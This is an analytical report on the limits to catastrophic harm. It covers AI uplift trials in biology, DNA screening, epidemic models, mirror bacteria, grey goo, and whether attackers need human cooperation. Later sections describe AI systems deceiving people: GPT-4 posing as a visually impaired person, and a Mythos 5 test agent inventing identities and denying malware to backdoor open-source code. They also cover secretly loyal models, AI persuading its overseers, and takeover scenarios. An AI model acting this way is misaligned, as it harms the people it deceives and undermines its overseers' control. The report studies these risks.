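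The trial does not rule out a worrying effect even for the models it tested. Given the internet group's success rate of 6.6%, the 95% interval for the main outcome is consistent with about 2% to 17% of people succeeding with AI. Righetti's threshold for concern is an increase of 10 percentage points among science graduates, on a complete task lasting up to three months. The upper end of the interval represents an increase of slightly more than that.

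The trial also cannot set a limit for later models. Four new frontier models came out while it was under way. METR's post proposes running similar trials about every six months, and reports that this one cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year. The result still gives later trials a baseline. If 20% of novices succeeded on the same tasks with a 2026 model, researchers could compare that with the roughly 6% who succeeded without AI, a figure experts had previously disagreed about.

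The test conditions could also have made the barrier look lower or higher than it is. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain materials or hide their work, which made the task easier for them than for an attacker. But they could not study at home, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for the models to examine. A determined attacker might learn to use the models much better.

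Developers' own studies are smaller. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that Anthropic ran trials with novices when it evaluated Claude 3.7 and Claude 4, and that some earlier studies had only 8 to 10 participants. If 6% of novices can complete a sequence of tasks, a study of ten people has a better than even chance of recording no successes. Such a study might detect progress on individual steps, but it provides almost no evidence about whether novices can complete the whole sequence.

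Larger studies have mostly tested planning and analysis on a computer. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, describes an OpenAI study of 100 people in which GPT-4 gave at most a mild benefit over the internet alone, too small to distinguish from chance. In a 2026 study of eight sets of computer-based tasks, novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. If the chain model is right, this gain applies to the stages people can complete on a computer, and the practical stages still limit the total.

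### Automated and contract laboratories

Attackers who lack practical skill could try to outsource the work to a contract laboratory, which does experiments for paying customers, or to a cloud laboratory, where robots carry out instructions that customers send over the internet. In the five-stage example, suppose that three stages are laboratory work and that automation raises the chance of success at each from 30% to 90%. The overall chance of success would then rise 27-fold, from 0.24% to 6.6%.

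AI can increasingly direct automated laboratory equipment. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* reports that AI agents outperformed the median expert on laboratory-automation tasks, and that AI systems had earlier planned and carried out physical experiments by themselves. OpenAI now has outside testers examine how much of a laboratory workflow its models can complete alone. According to Turner (2026) in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, the testers asked GPT-6.2 Astra to modify the DNA of three harmless organisms in a simulation and to design checks on its results.

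A simulation leaves out spilled samples and faulty equipment, so success in one wouldn't prove that a model could run a real laboratory. Homeland Security News Wire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1*, published in October 2026, reports no public evidence that an AI agent has conducted unsupervised experiments to create a dangerous agent. If an AI agent could do this, Righetti's figures for how soon people give up would no longer apply, because software wouldn't stop after three months out of boredom. It could also run many experiments in parallel, which might help an attacker search for a more harmful pathogen.

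Outside laboratories also give defenders a place to intervene. Customers have to tell the laboratory something about the experiment, and the laboratory can check their identity, refuse the work and keep records. This protection disappears if automated equipment becomes cheap enough for an attacker to own. Governments have begun to treat the equipment as sensitive. In October 2026, the US Treasury proposed rules on American investment abroad that would put laboratory automation and cloud laboratories among the prohibited technologies, according to National Law Review's *Treasury Proposes to Include Biotechnology as Prohibited Technology under COINS Act*. But the proposal concerns rival countries' industries and would do little about a domestic attacker.

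### Screening DNA orders

Researchers routinely buy synthetic DNA from companies that make it to order. A company that screens orders compares each one with sequences linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins, and checks who the customer is. Screening makes one stage of the chain harder while AI makes others easier. If it cuts an attacker's chance of success at that stage from 80% to 20%, the overall chance falls by three-quarters, however good the attacker's laboratory advice is. AI might also help attackers get around the checks, which Righetti includes among the kinds of operational help that could weaken the barriers.

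On 5 November 2026, the White House issued a stricter policy for screening DNA synthesis, which will take full effect in October 2027. Anyone who receives federal money for life-science research will have to buy synthetic DNA from certified suppliers, according to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*. The suppliers must use screening tools that a government standards agency has verified, report suspicious orders, and keep records for at least eight years. Machines that make DNA in a customer's own laboratory must block any job that a verified screening tool hasn't authorised. Institutions that break the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years.

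The policy doesn't bind privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals, and a later administration could revise it. NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, wants Congress to extend the rules to every supplier that sells in the United States, and bills in both chambers would move in that direction. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) presents an open letter for compulsory screening, signed by leaders of American DNA manufacturers, which would have to comply, and by the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI.

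DNA is sold internationally, so national rules leave some suppliers uncovered. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) discusses parallel efforts in Britain, the European Union and New Zealand, and suggests that American rules could spread without a treaty if foreign companies had to screen orders to sell in the US market. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Joshua, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out the 2030 goals of the funder Sentinel Bio, which wants more than 80% of providers to screen both orders and customers, and 90% to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests, while legitimate researchers can still buy DNA cheaply and easily.

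## Hazards that copy themselves

DNA screening and the other laboratory barriers work only until someone releases a pathogen. After that, a contagious pathogen copies itself inside the people it infects, so premise 2 (that harm rises no faster than the supply of some input) no longer holds.

A larger release mostly saves the attacker time. If cases double every five days, starting with a thousand times as much of the pathogen puts the outbreak only about 50 days ahead. Any limit on the toll has to come from the hosts, the environment or the response.

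### The final size of an epidemic

Epidemiologists use a standard equation to work out how many people an epidemic infects if nobody intervenes. R0 is the average number of people each case infects when nobody is immune, and z is the share of the population that ever catches the disease:

1 − z = exp(−R0 × z)

*Quantifying the impact of individual and collective compliance with infection control measures* derives an equation for z, the share of a population that catches a disease over a whole epidemic. If each case passes the disease on R0 times, the average person receives R0 × z transmissions. In a large population these arrive almost independently, so the chance that a given person receives none is exp(−R0 × z). That chance must equal 1 − z, the share of people who escape infection.

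| R0 | Share ever infected | Share immune when cases start to fall | Fatality rate at which 10% of the population dies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 58% | 33% | 17% |
| 2 | 80% | 50% | 13% |
| 3 | 94% | 67% | 11% |

Cases start to fall once a share 1 − 1/R0 of the population is immune, because each case then infects fewer than one other person on average. The epidemic still infects many more people after that point, because a large number of people are already ill and keep passing the disease on.

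In this model, the size of an attacker's initial release hardly affects how many people are eventually infected. *Dynamic properties of Kermack-McKendrick-like models* derives a version of the equation in which the first cases appear only as a small extra term. With an R0 of 2 and a population of 8 billion, starting with 10,000 cases instead of 10 would add about 7,000 later infections to a total of 6.4 billion. The number of first cases matters more for whether an epidemic starts at all. Under the simplest assumptions, an outbreak with an R0 of 2 that begins with one case has about a 20% chance of dying out by luck, while one that begins with ten cases almost never does.

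The equation assumes a large, closed population in which everyone mixes evenly, is equally susceptible, and stays immune after recovering. *Mathematical epidemiology* also assumes that nobody dies of the disease, which keeps the population constant. Real populations differ on every point. Uneven mixing usually lowers the share infected, because the people with the most contacts tend to catch the disease early and their immunity then protects others. Fading immunity has the opposite effect, because people can catch the disease again. The equation is therefore a reference point for an uncontrolled epidemic, and the only true ceiling it implies is that a disease can't infect more people than the population contains.

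### What limits the deaths

The number of deaths is the population multiplied by the share infected and the fatality rate. A disease that infects 80% of people and kills 1% of those infected would cause about 64 million deaths worldwide, less than a tenth of the threshold for a global catastrophe. The fatality rate depends on the pathogen and on medical care, so it can rise during an epidemic if hospitals run out of staff or oxygen.

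Isolation can protect a population completely. During the 1918 influenza pandemic, the governor of American Samoa strictly quarantined ships, and the territory recorded no influenza deaths. Neighbouring Western Samoa let an infected ship dock and lost about a fifth of its people. Few places today could isolate themselves so thoroughly, and those that did would need enough food, fuel and medicine to last through the epidemic.

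People also change their behaviour when a disease becomes common. *Final Size for Epidemic Models with Asymptomatic Transmission* points out that this invalidates the usual derivation, because someone who has become cautious is less likely to catch the disease from a late case than from an early one. A deadlier disease would probably frighten people into staying at home sooner. But it might also frighten away the nurses, drivers and power workers whose work keeps others alive, causing deaths that the equation doesn't count.

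Countermeasures work by pushing the average number of new infections per case below one. With an R0 of 3, that means preventing more than two-thirds of transmissions. They must also start early, because if cases double every five days, 1,000 cases become a billion in 100 days. The first COVID-19 vaccines reached the public about eleven months after scientists published the virus's genome. In an epidemic that fast, a vaccine that took as long would help only the people whom other measures had kept from infection until then. The speed at which a disease spreads therefore limits how quickly harm grows but doesn't cap the total.

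### The record of past pandemics

The Black Death killed perhaps a third to a half of Europe's population between 1347 and 1351, and many people in the Middle East. Estimates of the world's population at the time are rough, but the plague may have killed more than 10% of all people. If so, a natural disease has already caused a global catastrophe, and the historical record can't support a ceiling below that level.

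No pandemic of the past century or so has killed close to 10% of the world's population. The 1918 influenza killed about 50 million people by a common estimate, or just under 3%. COVID-19 caused around 15 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, or about 0.2%. Some isolated populations have lost a far larger share. The indigenous population of the Americas fell by as much as 90% in the century and a half after 1492, according to some estimates, though historians can't easily separate the effect of disease from those of war, forced labour and hunger.

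Antibiotics, vaccines and clean water give people today protections that medieval Europeans lacked, but air travel can carry a disease to every continent within days. The historical record contains only a handful of very large outbreaks, all of them natural, so it gives little information about the worst disease that could exist.

### Do deadly diseases spread less?

Since the 1980s, most biologists have expected pathogens to evolve towards some intermediate level of lethality, because whatever makes a pathogen spread well, such as multiplying fast inside the body, often also makes it dangerous. Before then, biologists long expected pathogens to become harmless. They reasoned that a pathogen which kills its host quickly loses the chance to infect others, so evolution should favour milder strains. The same reasoning is a common basis for optimism that the deadliest diseases should die out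 on their own.

The best-known test of the idea that diseases evolve to become milder began in 1950, when Australian scientists released the myxoma virus to reduce the country's rabbit population. The original strain killed more than 99% of the rabbits it infected. Within a few years, less lethal strains had become the most common, apparently because rabbits that survived longer infected more others. But those strains still killed most of the rabbits they infected, and the rabbit population had already collapsed. A disease takes many rounds of infection to evolve into a milder form, so evolution offers little protection during the first wave.

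The trade-off is also weak for some diseases. Smallpox killed roughly 30% of the people it infected and persisted for centuries. HIV kills nearly everyone who goes untreated, but it takes about ten years, and carriers can infect others for most of that time. A pathogen that can live in several species, or outside any host, depends even less on keeping its victims alive. One fungus that infects amphibians has probably driven about 90 species to extinction, partly because it can survive in tougher species after the vulnerable ones have gone. The trade-off is a tendency among pathogens that depend on a single host, and it doesn't set a maximum lethality.

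### Mirror bacteria

Mirror bacteria are hypothetical organisms that might escape most of the natural checks on disease. Many biological molecules can exist in two forms that are mirror images, like a left and a right hand. All known life builds its DNA from right-handed components and its proteins from left-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout. Evolution couldn't produce one, because every such molecule would have to reverse at once, but scientists might eventually build one.

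In *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024), 38 scientists warned against creating mirror bacteria. Some had held this as a long-term goal, and most had at first doubted that mirror bacteria posed a major risk. They gave reasons why natural checks might fail. Immune systems recognise invaders largely by the shape of their molecules, and a mirror molecule may not fit the body's receptors. In experiments, mirror proteins resist the cutting that immune cells rely on to display fragments of an invader, and they don't reliably trigger antibodies. The viruses that normally kill bacteria couldn't infect a mirror bacterium, many of the microbes that eat bacteria might be unable to digest it, and most antibiotics made by competing microbes might not affect it.

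Bacteria regularly enter the body through small breaks in the skin, gut and lungs, and the immune system normally clears them. If it couldn't clear mirror bacteria, they might multiply unchecked in many species without having to adapt to each one. Adamala and colleagues could not rule out lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans.

The final-size equation wouldn't describe such an outbreak, because it assumes that people catch the disease only from one another and that the epidemic therefore ends when too few susceptible people remain. Bacteria that grew in soil and water could keep infecting people and crops from there, even if nobody passed them on. A successful response would also have to reach much further than a vaccination campaign. WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) describes new drugs and vaccines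 for humans as possible but extremely difficult to develop and deploy, and protecting every affected species and the environment as probably impossible. A long warning period is little help if defenders have no countermeasures they can use at that scale.

### Doubts about the danger

Sceptics question both whether anyone could build mirror bacteria and whether the bacteria would thrive. Ting Zhu, a molecular biologist at Westlake University in China who makes mirror-image molecules, doubts that they could be built. Zhu (2025) says that a mirror organism would require hundreds to thousands of components in reversed form and that building one would face "monumental conceptual and technical barriers". Kate Adamala, the lead author of the warning, replies that the remaining steps don't depend on breakthroughs that might never happen. She told Scientific American that she could list those steps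 (*Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*). Both sides think the technology is some way off. Adamala and colleagues estimated at least a decade, and two of them later gave a range of 10 to 30 years in Think Global Health. These forecasts are for human research, and AI that accelerated biology could bring the date forward.

The second doubt is about how well a mirror bacterium would survive against normal life. Uzoigwe, in *Reflecting on chiral chimeric cancer and microbes*, proposes that such organisms would suffer "almost insuperable disadvantages". On this hypothesis, some immune defences don't depend on handedness and others can recognise both forms, while the molecules the bacterium uses to attack normal organisms would be the wrong shape to work on them. Ornes (2026), in *No one’s sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*, reports a related argument that the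 immune system already recognises certain sugars in both forms. Andy Ellington, a synthetic biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, told Ornes that mirror life was "about position 382 on my list" of threats to humanity, though he also thinks the risk is very difficult to assess because so much is unknown.

The immunologist Timothy Hand was not worried at first, for a similar reason. The body can make antibodies against almost any shape, so he saw no reason why a mirror image should be different. He changed his mind when he considered the earlier steps, in which immune cells must detect and capture the invader using receptors that are themselves handed. If those steps fail, the body may never begin to make antibodies.

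Experiments with mirror molecules could safely test parts of this disagreement, but they can't show how a whole organism would behave in a forest or an ocean. The only direct test would be to create the organism, and the harm might be irreversible by the time the results were known. Adamala and colleagues therefore put the burden of proof on anyone who wants to build one. Little is lost by doing so, because chemists can make useful mirror molecules without mirror bacteria.

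### The policy response

The warning changed policy unusually quickly for a technology that doesn't exist. According to Ornes, by spring 2026 UNESCO had recommended a precautionary worldwide moratorium on creating mirror cells, and the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and other funders had said they would not pay for research leading to such cells. The United Nations University (UNU) quotes a March 2026 brief from the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board as calling the risks of mirror molecules low and those of self-replicating mirror life "extraordinarily high". The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that the scientists who issued the warning don't believe anyone is now trying to create mirror bacteria.

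The remaining disagreement is about where research should stop. Adamala and others would stop before mirror ribosomes, the cell machinery that assembles proteins, because they see few obstacles to a living cell after that. Zhu wants to develop mirror ribosomes because they could make medically useful molecules more efficiently than chemistry can, and he sees a large gap between them and a living cell. Carnegie Endowment (2025) suggests starting with an international code of conduct and voluntary commitments from scientists and funders, and regulating enabling technologies only after more discussion. Voluntary commitments can restrain respectable laboratories, but they wouldn't stop a state or group that wanted the organism as a weapon. The main protection against such an attacker is still the difficulty of the science.

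### Freitas's calculation for self-copying machines

Machines that built copies of themselves from living matter would be an even more extreme hazard. In his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, the engineer Eric Drexler imagined tough artificial "bacteria" that could reduce the biosphere to dust within days, a scenario that became known as grey goo. Robert Freitas, a researcher at the nanotechnology company Zyvex, tried to calculate how fast this could happen. His paper *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (2000) is still the clearest attempt to derive a physical bound on a self-copying hazard.

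Freitas assumes that the machines would be built mainly of carbon and would feed on living things, which supply both carbon and energy. Ordinary rock contains far too little energy to power them. He estimates that the smallest plausible machine would contain about 70 million atoms and could copy itself in 100 seconds. If nothing else slowed the process, the descendants of one machine could consume all life on Earth, about 5 × 10^15 kilograms, in about two hours. Starting with a million machines would save only 23 minutes, so the attacker's own supply matters little.

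Distance would slow the machines' spread, but not enough to be reassuring. Winds of 10 metres per second would take about a month to carry them across the planet from a single release site, but only six hours from 10,000 evenly spaced sites.

Heat is a tighter limit. Freitas takes from Drexler an estimate that building each kilogram of machine would release about 100 megajoules. For the whole biosphere, that comes to

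5 × 10^15 kg × 10^8 J/kg = 5 × 10^23 J

The Earth can lose this heat only by radiating it into space, and it radiates more as it warms, in proportion to the fourth power of its absolute temperature. In Freitas's simplified model, 4 °C of warming makes the planet radiate about 10^16 more watts, roughly 500 times humanity's present energy use. At that rate, losing the heat takes 5 × 10^7 seconds, or about 19 months, which Freitas rounds to 20. Machines that worked faster would warm the planet by more than 4 °C. The table shows how the time depends on the warming and on the heat released per kilogram.

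| Heat per kilogram | Time at 4 °C warmer | Time at 19 °C warmer | Time at the boiling point of water |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 megajoules | 19 months | 4 months | 12 days |
| 10 megajoules | 2 months | 12 days | 28 hours |
| 0.1 megajoules | 14 hours | 3 hours | 17 minutes |

Freitas chose 4 °C because he thought it close to the smallest warming that climate scientists would notice immediately. He concludes that defenders would have ample warning, since slow machines would take many months and fast ones would produce detectable heat. He recommends continuous infrared monitoring by satellite, research on defences, and an immediate international moratorium on building self-copying machines that can forage for themselves.

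The result depends heavily on the figure of 100 megajoules. Freitas argues that early designs would be wasteful, and notes that plants, after billions of years of evolution, still use about 38 megajoules per kilogram of carbon they capture. But Drexler thought that 0.1 megajoules might be possible in theory, which would cut the time from 19 months to 14 hours. Freitas knew of no design that could achieve this. The speed limit therefore rests partly on a judgement about engineering, even though the physics of radiation is certain.

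Every time in the table is for the destruction of the whole biosphere. Heat limits how fast the machines can work and how well they can hide, but not how much they eventually consume. If they took 20 years, they would warm the planet by only about 0.3 °C. Freitas expects that regular sampling of soil, water and air would reveal such a slow spread. He also thinks plants might regrow fast enough to offset the loss of somewhere between 0.4% and 10% of the world's living matter each year. Above that rate, only defenders could prevent total loss.

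### Objections to the calculation

Critics on internet mailing lists found weaknesses within weeks. McCluskey (2000), in *New paper on Grey Goo problem*, pointed out that the machines wouldn't have to convert living things to kill them. They could turn 10% of the material they encountered into new machines and cut up or store the rest. That would reduce the heat to about a tenth, so the destruction would take two months instead of 20 for the same warming. McCluskey suspected that even more dangerous strategies existed, and argued that the limit should be calculated from the least energy needed to kill. This objection seems correct, and it matters beyond nanotechnology, because a limit on one method of causing harm doesn't limit the harm other methods could cause.

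Finney (2000), in *Freitas on Gray Goo*, disputed the claim about warning time. If machines already scattered across the planet all began to multiply at once, they would have consumed only about 0.0001% of living matter when the warming reached 4 °C. Six or seven more doublings, at 100 seconds each, would heat the surface to the boiling point of water, so Finney concluded that defenders would have only minutes to respond.

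That is probably too short, because it is based on the temperature rising as soon as the heat appears. By Freitas's figures for the atmosphere, the same heat output would take about four hours to warm all the air by one degree. But Freitas also argues that much of the heat would stay near the ground, where most living things are, so the warning could still be far shorter than his conclusion implies.

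Freitas also considers machines that float in the air, build themselves mainly from carbon dioxide and run on sunlight. Starting from a single machine, and ignoring the time needed to spread, they would block 1% of sunlight after 1.85 days and nearly all of it after two days. If defenders detected them at the 1% point, they would have about three and a half hours to respond before nearly all sunlight was blocked. Growth would then slow sharply, because the machines would shade one another. Freitas proposes dropping 88,000 tonnes of defensive machines from a million sites to filter the air. Defenders would need to have built and positioned these machines beforehand, using technology as advanced as the attacker's.

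McCluskey was also troubled by the suggestion that detection is the hardest part. People have detected AIDS, wildfires and invasions without being able to prevent major damage. He saw no obvious reason why the technology for containing such threats should improve faster than the technology for creating them. Premise 3, that AI cannot enlarge the supply before defenders respond, therefore requires an effective response as well as detection.

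### Whether such machines are possible

Freitas's calculation assumes that somebody could build the machines, which many chemists doubt. The most prominent skeptic was Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in chemistry. He argued that a machine couldn't assemble arbitrary structures atom by atom. Its "fingers" would themselves be made of atoms, so they would be too thick to fit into the space where the reaction takes place, and the atoms they held would stick to them instead of going where the designer wanted.

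Drexler answered that his designs used no such fingers and would instead bring reactive molecules together in controlled positions. He cited enzymes and ribosomes as proof that molecular machines can build complicated things. In an exchange that *Chemical & Engineering News* published in 2003, Smalley replied that enzymes and ribosomes work in water, which restricts what they can make, and that Drexler had no comparable chemistry for building hard materials such as diamond. The two men did not reach agreement. In 2006 the US National Research Council reviewed the idea and concluded that nobody could reliably predict how fast, accurate or efficient such manufacturing might eventually become.

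Even if molecular manufacturing works, it doesn't require machines that roam and feed themselves. Drexler and Chris Phoenix argued in 2004 that fixed factories using prepared chemicals would be simpler and more efficient. Freitas also thought that machines able to live on the whole biosphere would be hard to build and very unlikely to arise by accident. That makes a laboratory accident less worrying, but it doesn't rule out someone deliberately building such machines to cause destruction.

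Smalley's objections don't apply to bacteria, which already have working molecular machinery and can copy themselves in as little as 15 minutes. But Freitas notes that bacteria can digest only certain kinds of living matter and need suitable temperatures and acidity. No known organism combines their speed with the unrestricted diet that grey goo would need.

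## Human cooperation

Leaders who set out to kill or subdue millions of people have needed many helpers, including soldiers to carry out orders, technicians to keep equipment running, and officials to move money. Any of these people can refuse, which may limit the harm. This limit would not apply to a pathogen that is already spreading, because it no longer needs anyone's help.

Some attempts to seize power have failed because people refused to cooperate. In March 1920, Wolfgang Kapp and a group of officers took control of Berlin. Civil servants ignored their orders, the central bank would not give them money, and a general strike shut down the city. The coup collapsed within five days. In August 1991, members of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the attempt to overthrow Mikhail Gorbachev failed on its third day.

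People often go along with terrible orders. Christopher Browning's *Ordinary Men* (1992) describes a German police battalion of about 500 men in occupied Poland. Before its first massacre, the commander offered to excuse any man who felt unable to take part, and only about a dozen accepted at once. The battalion went on to shoot at least 38,000 Jews, or about 76 per man. At that rate, killing 800 million people would take more than 10 million willing helpers, though far fewer with more destructive weapons.

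Helpers can also give a plan away. If each of n people has an independent chance r of reporting it, the chance that nobody does is

(1 − r)ⁿ

If each member of a group independently has a 2% chance of exposing its secret, a group of ten keeps the secret 82% of the time, and a group of 100 only 13% of the time. An attacker who could replace 90 of the 100 people with machines would be about six times as likely to avoid exposure, so automation could loosen the limit that the need for cooperation places on the scale of harm.

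An attacker can get round refusal by replacing people, persuading them, paying them or deceiving them about what they are doing.

### Replacing people

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that AI could let a very small group take over a country. They have in mind heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI companies. Their argument comes down to four premises:

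1. Anyone who wanted to seize power has so far needed many people to cooperate, and the chance that they would refuse has been an important protection.
2. AI will become able to do the work of those people.
3. Someone could make the AI systems loyal to one person or a small group.
4. A small group could have sole access to the most capable systems, so its opponents could not use equally good ones to resist.

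The first premise is partly right. In *Seizing Power* (2014), the political scientist Naunihal Singh describes military coups as coordination problems. Most officers want to be on the winning side, so plotters need few active supporters if they can convince the rest of the army that they have already won. A coup therefore takes fewer willing people than the size of the army suggests, and a would-be dictator would have to replace only enough of the army with machines to make resistance look hopeless.

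The second premise is a forecast. AI can already do some of the computer work that a coup would require. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did the work of a large team of hackers, and nobody had to recruit them. Holding a city without human forces would take armed machines that can replace infantry and police, and no country has these in large numbers. Armed forces may well build them for ordinary defence, since a country that kept human soldiers might fear losing to one that replaced them.

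Davidson and colleagues describe two ways AI systems could become loyal to a few people. A head of state might openly order that military systems obey him personally, or someone inside an AI company might secretly train a model to serve them while it appeared to behave normally. That model could then pass on its loyalty when it helped train its successors.

One objection is that developers can't yet reliably give an AI system any lasting aim, so if a leader dismissed his soldiers, the machines might not obey him either. This risk might deter a careful leader, but it would not protect others from a reckless one. Giving AI systems control of an army would also make it much easier for them to seize power for themselves.

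Developers could train AI systems to refuse unlawful orders, and might do so more consistently than armies train soldiers. But copies of one model tend to make the same decision. Among 10,000 soldiers, some will probably refuse to fire on a crowd, while 10,000 copies of a model may all refuse or all obey, depending on their training or instructions.

The fourth premise conflicts with Kapoor and Narayanan's view that rivals can match the leading systems within months. Davidson and colleagues expect the gap to widen if AI takes over AI research. They recommend that companies and governments ban the use of AI for coups, let outsiders examine models for hidden loyalties, and give several independent bodies access to the most powerful capabilities. Wider access would make a coup harder, but it could make other misuse easier unless those bodies controlled access carefully.

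### Persuading people

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI could change people's minds more effectively than skilled humans. Across four experiments, 6,923 people had 18,978 text conversations without being told whether their partner was a person or an AI. In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

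The human persuaders had strong incentives. The 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, chose the topics, spent about eight hours on paid research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Another group was the best performers in a tournament with 1,154 entrants. The table shows how far each group moved opinion compared with the control conversation.

| Persuader | Change in agreement, in percentage points |
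|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers from the tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | About 13 |

The coaching let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place, but this didn't significantly improve their results. Debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words, while the AI produced 294 words almost instantly. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters.

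The AI's advantage seems to come from the number of factual claims it can fit into a conversation, about 37 at full speed and 12 when slowed. It mattered little whether the claims were true, and participants who heard more false claims were hardly more likely to think their partner had made things up.

The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after talking to either an AI or one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with the control group, the AI increased the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers increased it by 6.6 pence.

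Most of these effects faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted participants five to ten months after the political conversations, the AI's effect on opinion had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. After about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision.

This is weak evidence that AI could recruit people to do serious harm. Giving away part of a £1 bonus costs almost nothing, and most people already approve of helping children. A recruit to a violent plot risks prison and has to overcome strong moral objections. Hackenburg and colleagues note earlier findings that AI's effects on attitudes and on behaviour can be unrelated, and that conversations packed with information are less effective at prompting political action. Their study tested only strangers, whereas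 real recruiters often build trust over months. Nobody yet knows whether repeated conversations with an AI would make its effects last.

A recruiter needs only a few unusual people, so the average person's response is a weak guide to whether recruitment would succeed. Ten thousand copies of a model could hold a million 14-minute conversations in about a day. If one person in 100,000 agreed to help and one in 1,000 went to the police, those conversations would produce ten recruits and 1,000 police reports. Approaching people at random would therefore be a poor way to run a secret plot, and an AI would do better to look first for people who already wanted to take part.

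The experiments are more relevant to the people who supervise AI systems. To gain more freedom, an AI might only need to convince a few employees, in writing, that some change was safe. Hackenburg and colleagues mention this risk. Knowing the subject gives only a little protection. The AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among less informed participants and 5.4 points among better informed ones.

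### Paying people

Employers, criminals and governments have long paid strangers to do things for them, and they can now arrange this without meeting, through messages that an AI could also send. In March 2024, a group of young men set fire to a London warehouse that held supplies for Ukraine. Their organiser had arranged the job over the messaging app Telegram with people linked to Russia's Wagner Group.

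AI makes less difference to payment than to the other methods of getting people to cooperate. It can find more candidates and negotiate with them all at once, but it doesn't lower the price people demand for risking prison. The money also has to come from somewhere, and *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* suggests that AI systems could earn it through research or financial trading. A government or a rich criminal already has money, so AI removes little of the difficulty for them.

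Paying people to help works best when the task looks harmless. In a test that OpenAI described when it released GPT-4 in 2023, the model asked a worker on the website TaskRabbit to solve a puzzle designed to keep out automated programs. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model claimed to be a person with poor eyesight, and the worker solved the puzzle.

### Deceiving people

People can't refuse to help with a harmful project if they don't know they are helping with one. At its peak, the Manhattan Project employed about 130,000 people, most of whom didn't know they were helping to build an atomic bomb. Secrecy on that scale required the authority of a government at war. An AI that ran a company might achieve something similar by dividing a harmful project into orders that would each look ordinary to the supplier.

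The clearest case of an AI agent deceiving people outside a laboratory comes from a test that went wrong in July 2026. The AI Security Institute (AISI) had given agents a hacking exercise on a simulated company network. AISI's *Incident Report* says the institute runs such tests with open internet access and some safety filters off to find out what the models can do. One agent, running Claude Mythos 5, wrongly concluded that it could reach its target by getting malicious code into real open-source software, which anyone can read and propose changes to.

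An AI agent invented a developer and proposed a change containing hidden malware. Sinan Can Demir, a 24-year-old student in Texas who was looking for projects to improve his CV, noticed the malware and posted a warning. The agent denied that the change contained malware, then used a second invented person to vouch for the first. Demir assumed he was arguing with a person because the lies were so obvious, according to NDTV's *AI Agent Lied To A Student*, which carries his interview with Reuters.

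Demir began to doubt his judgement when two apparent users contradicted him, according to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026). He then tested the code in isolation, with help from another copy of Claude, and confirmed that it was malicious. The agent also used false identities to email the software's maintainer, who decides which changes to accept. The maintainer rejected the change. The attempt lasted 34 hours, according to The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026), and AISI found no evidence that it had harmed anyone.

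AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. As The Hacker News points out, a single Mythos 5 agent took most of these actions, so they don't show how often the models behave this way or which is more deceptive. Radar Digital's *Mythos 5 acted without authorization in 9 of 43 AISI tests* (2026) implies a rate of about one run in five for Mythos 5, though under conditions very unlike ordinary use. AISI itself urged caution because its test design choices had partly enabled the behaviour, according to SC Media's *AI agents caught using social engineering in UK security tests*.

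The attack depended on the maintainer's cooperation, and his refusal stopped it. If he had accepted the change, the malware could have reached everyone who later downloaded the software, without anyone asking for their consent. An attacker could also try other maintainers. If an AI approached 1,000 and 99% refused, ten would still accept. The main obstacle for such an attacker is that people like Demir warn others, so each failed attempt can make the next one harder.

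### Whether AI needs a body

Karnofsky disputes sceptics' common objection that software can't overpower anyone because it has no body. He asks readers to imagine a huge and growing population of skilled people on another planet who want to bring down civilisation and can reach Earth only through the internet. He thinks we would be right to worry about them, and therefore about AI systems in the same position. They could recruit human allies, threaten political leaders, earn money and operate machines remotely.

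He also expects companies and armies to connect AI to cars, robots and drones because doing so would be profitable or useful. The systems could behave well until they had a good chance of winning together. If humans tried to switch off the servers, the AI might already be running from its own headquarters, with enough weapons to make governments hesitate to attack it.

Karnofsky considers two further objections. The first is that rival companies and governments would each have AI, so none could dominate. He replies that this balance doesn't help if the AI systems side with one another against people. The second is that people would see warning signs. He compares the situation to a civil war, which usually has warning signs but can still break out quickly once rebels see an opportunity.

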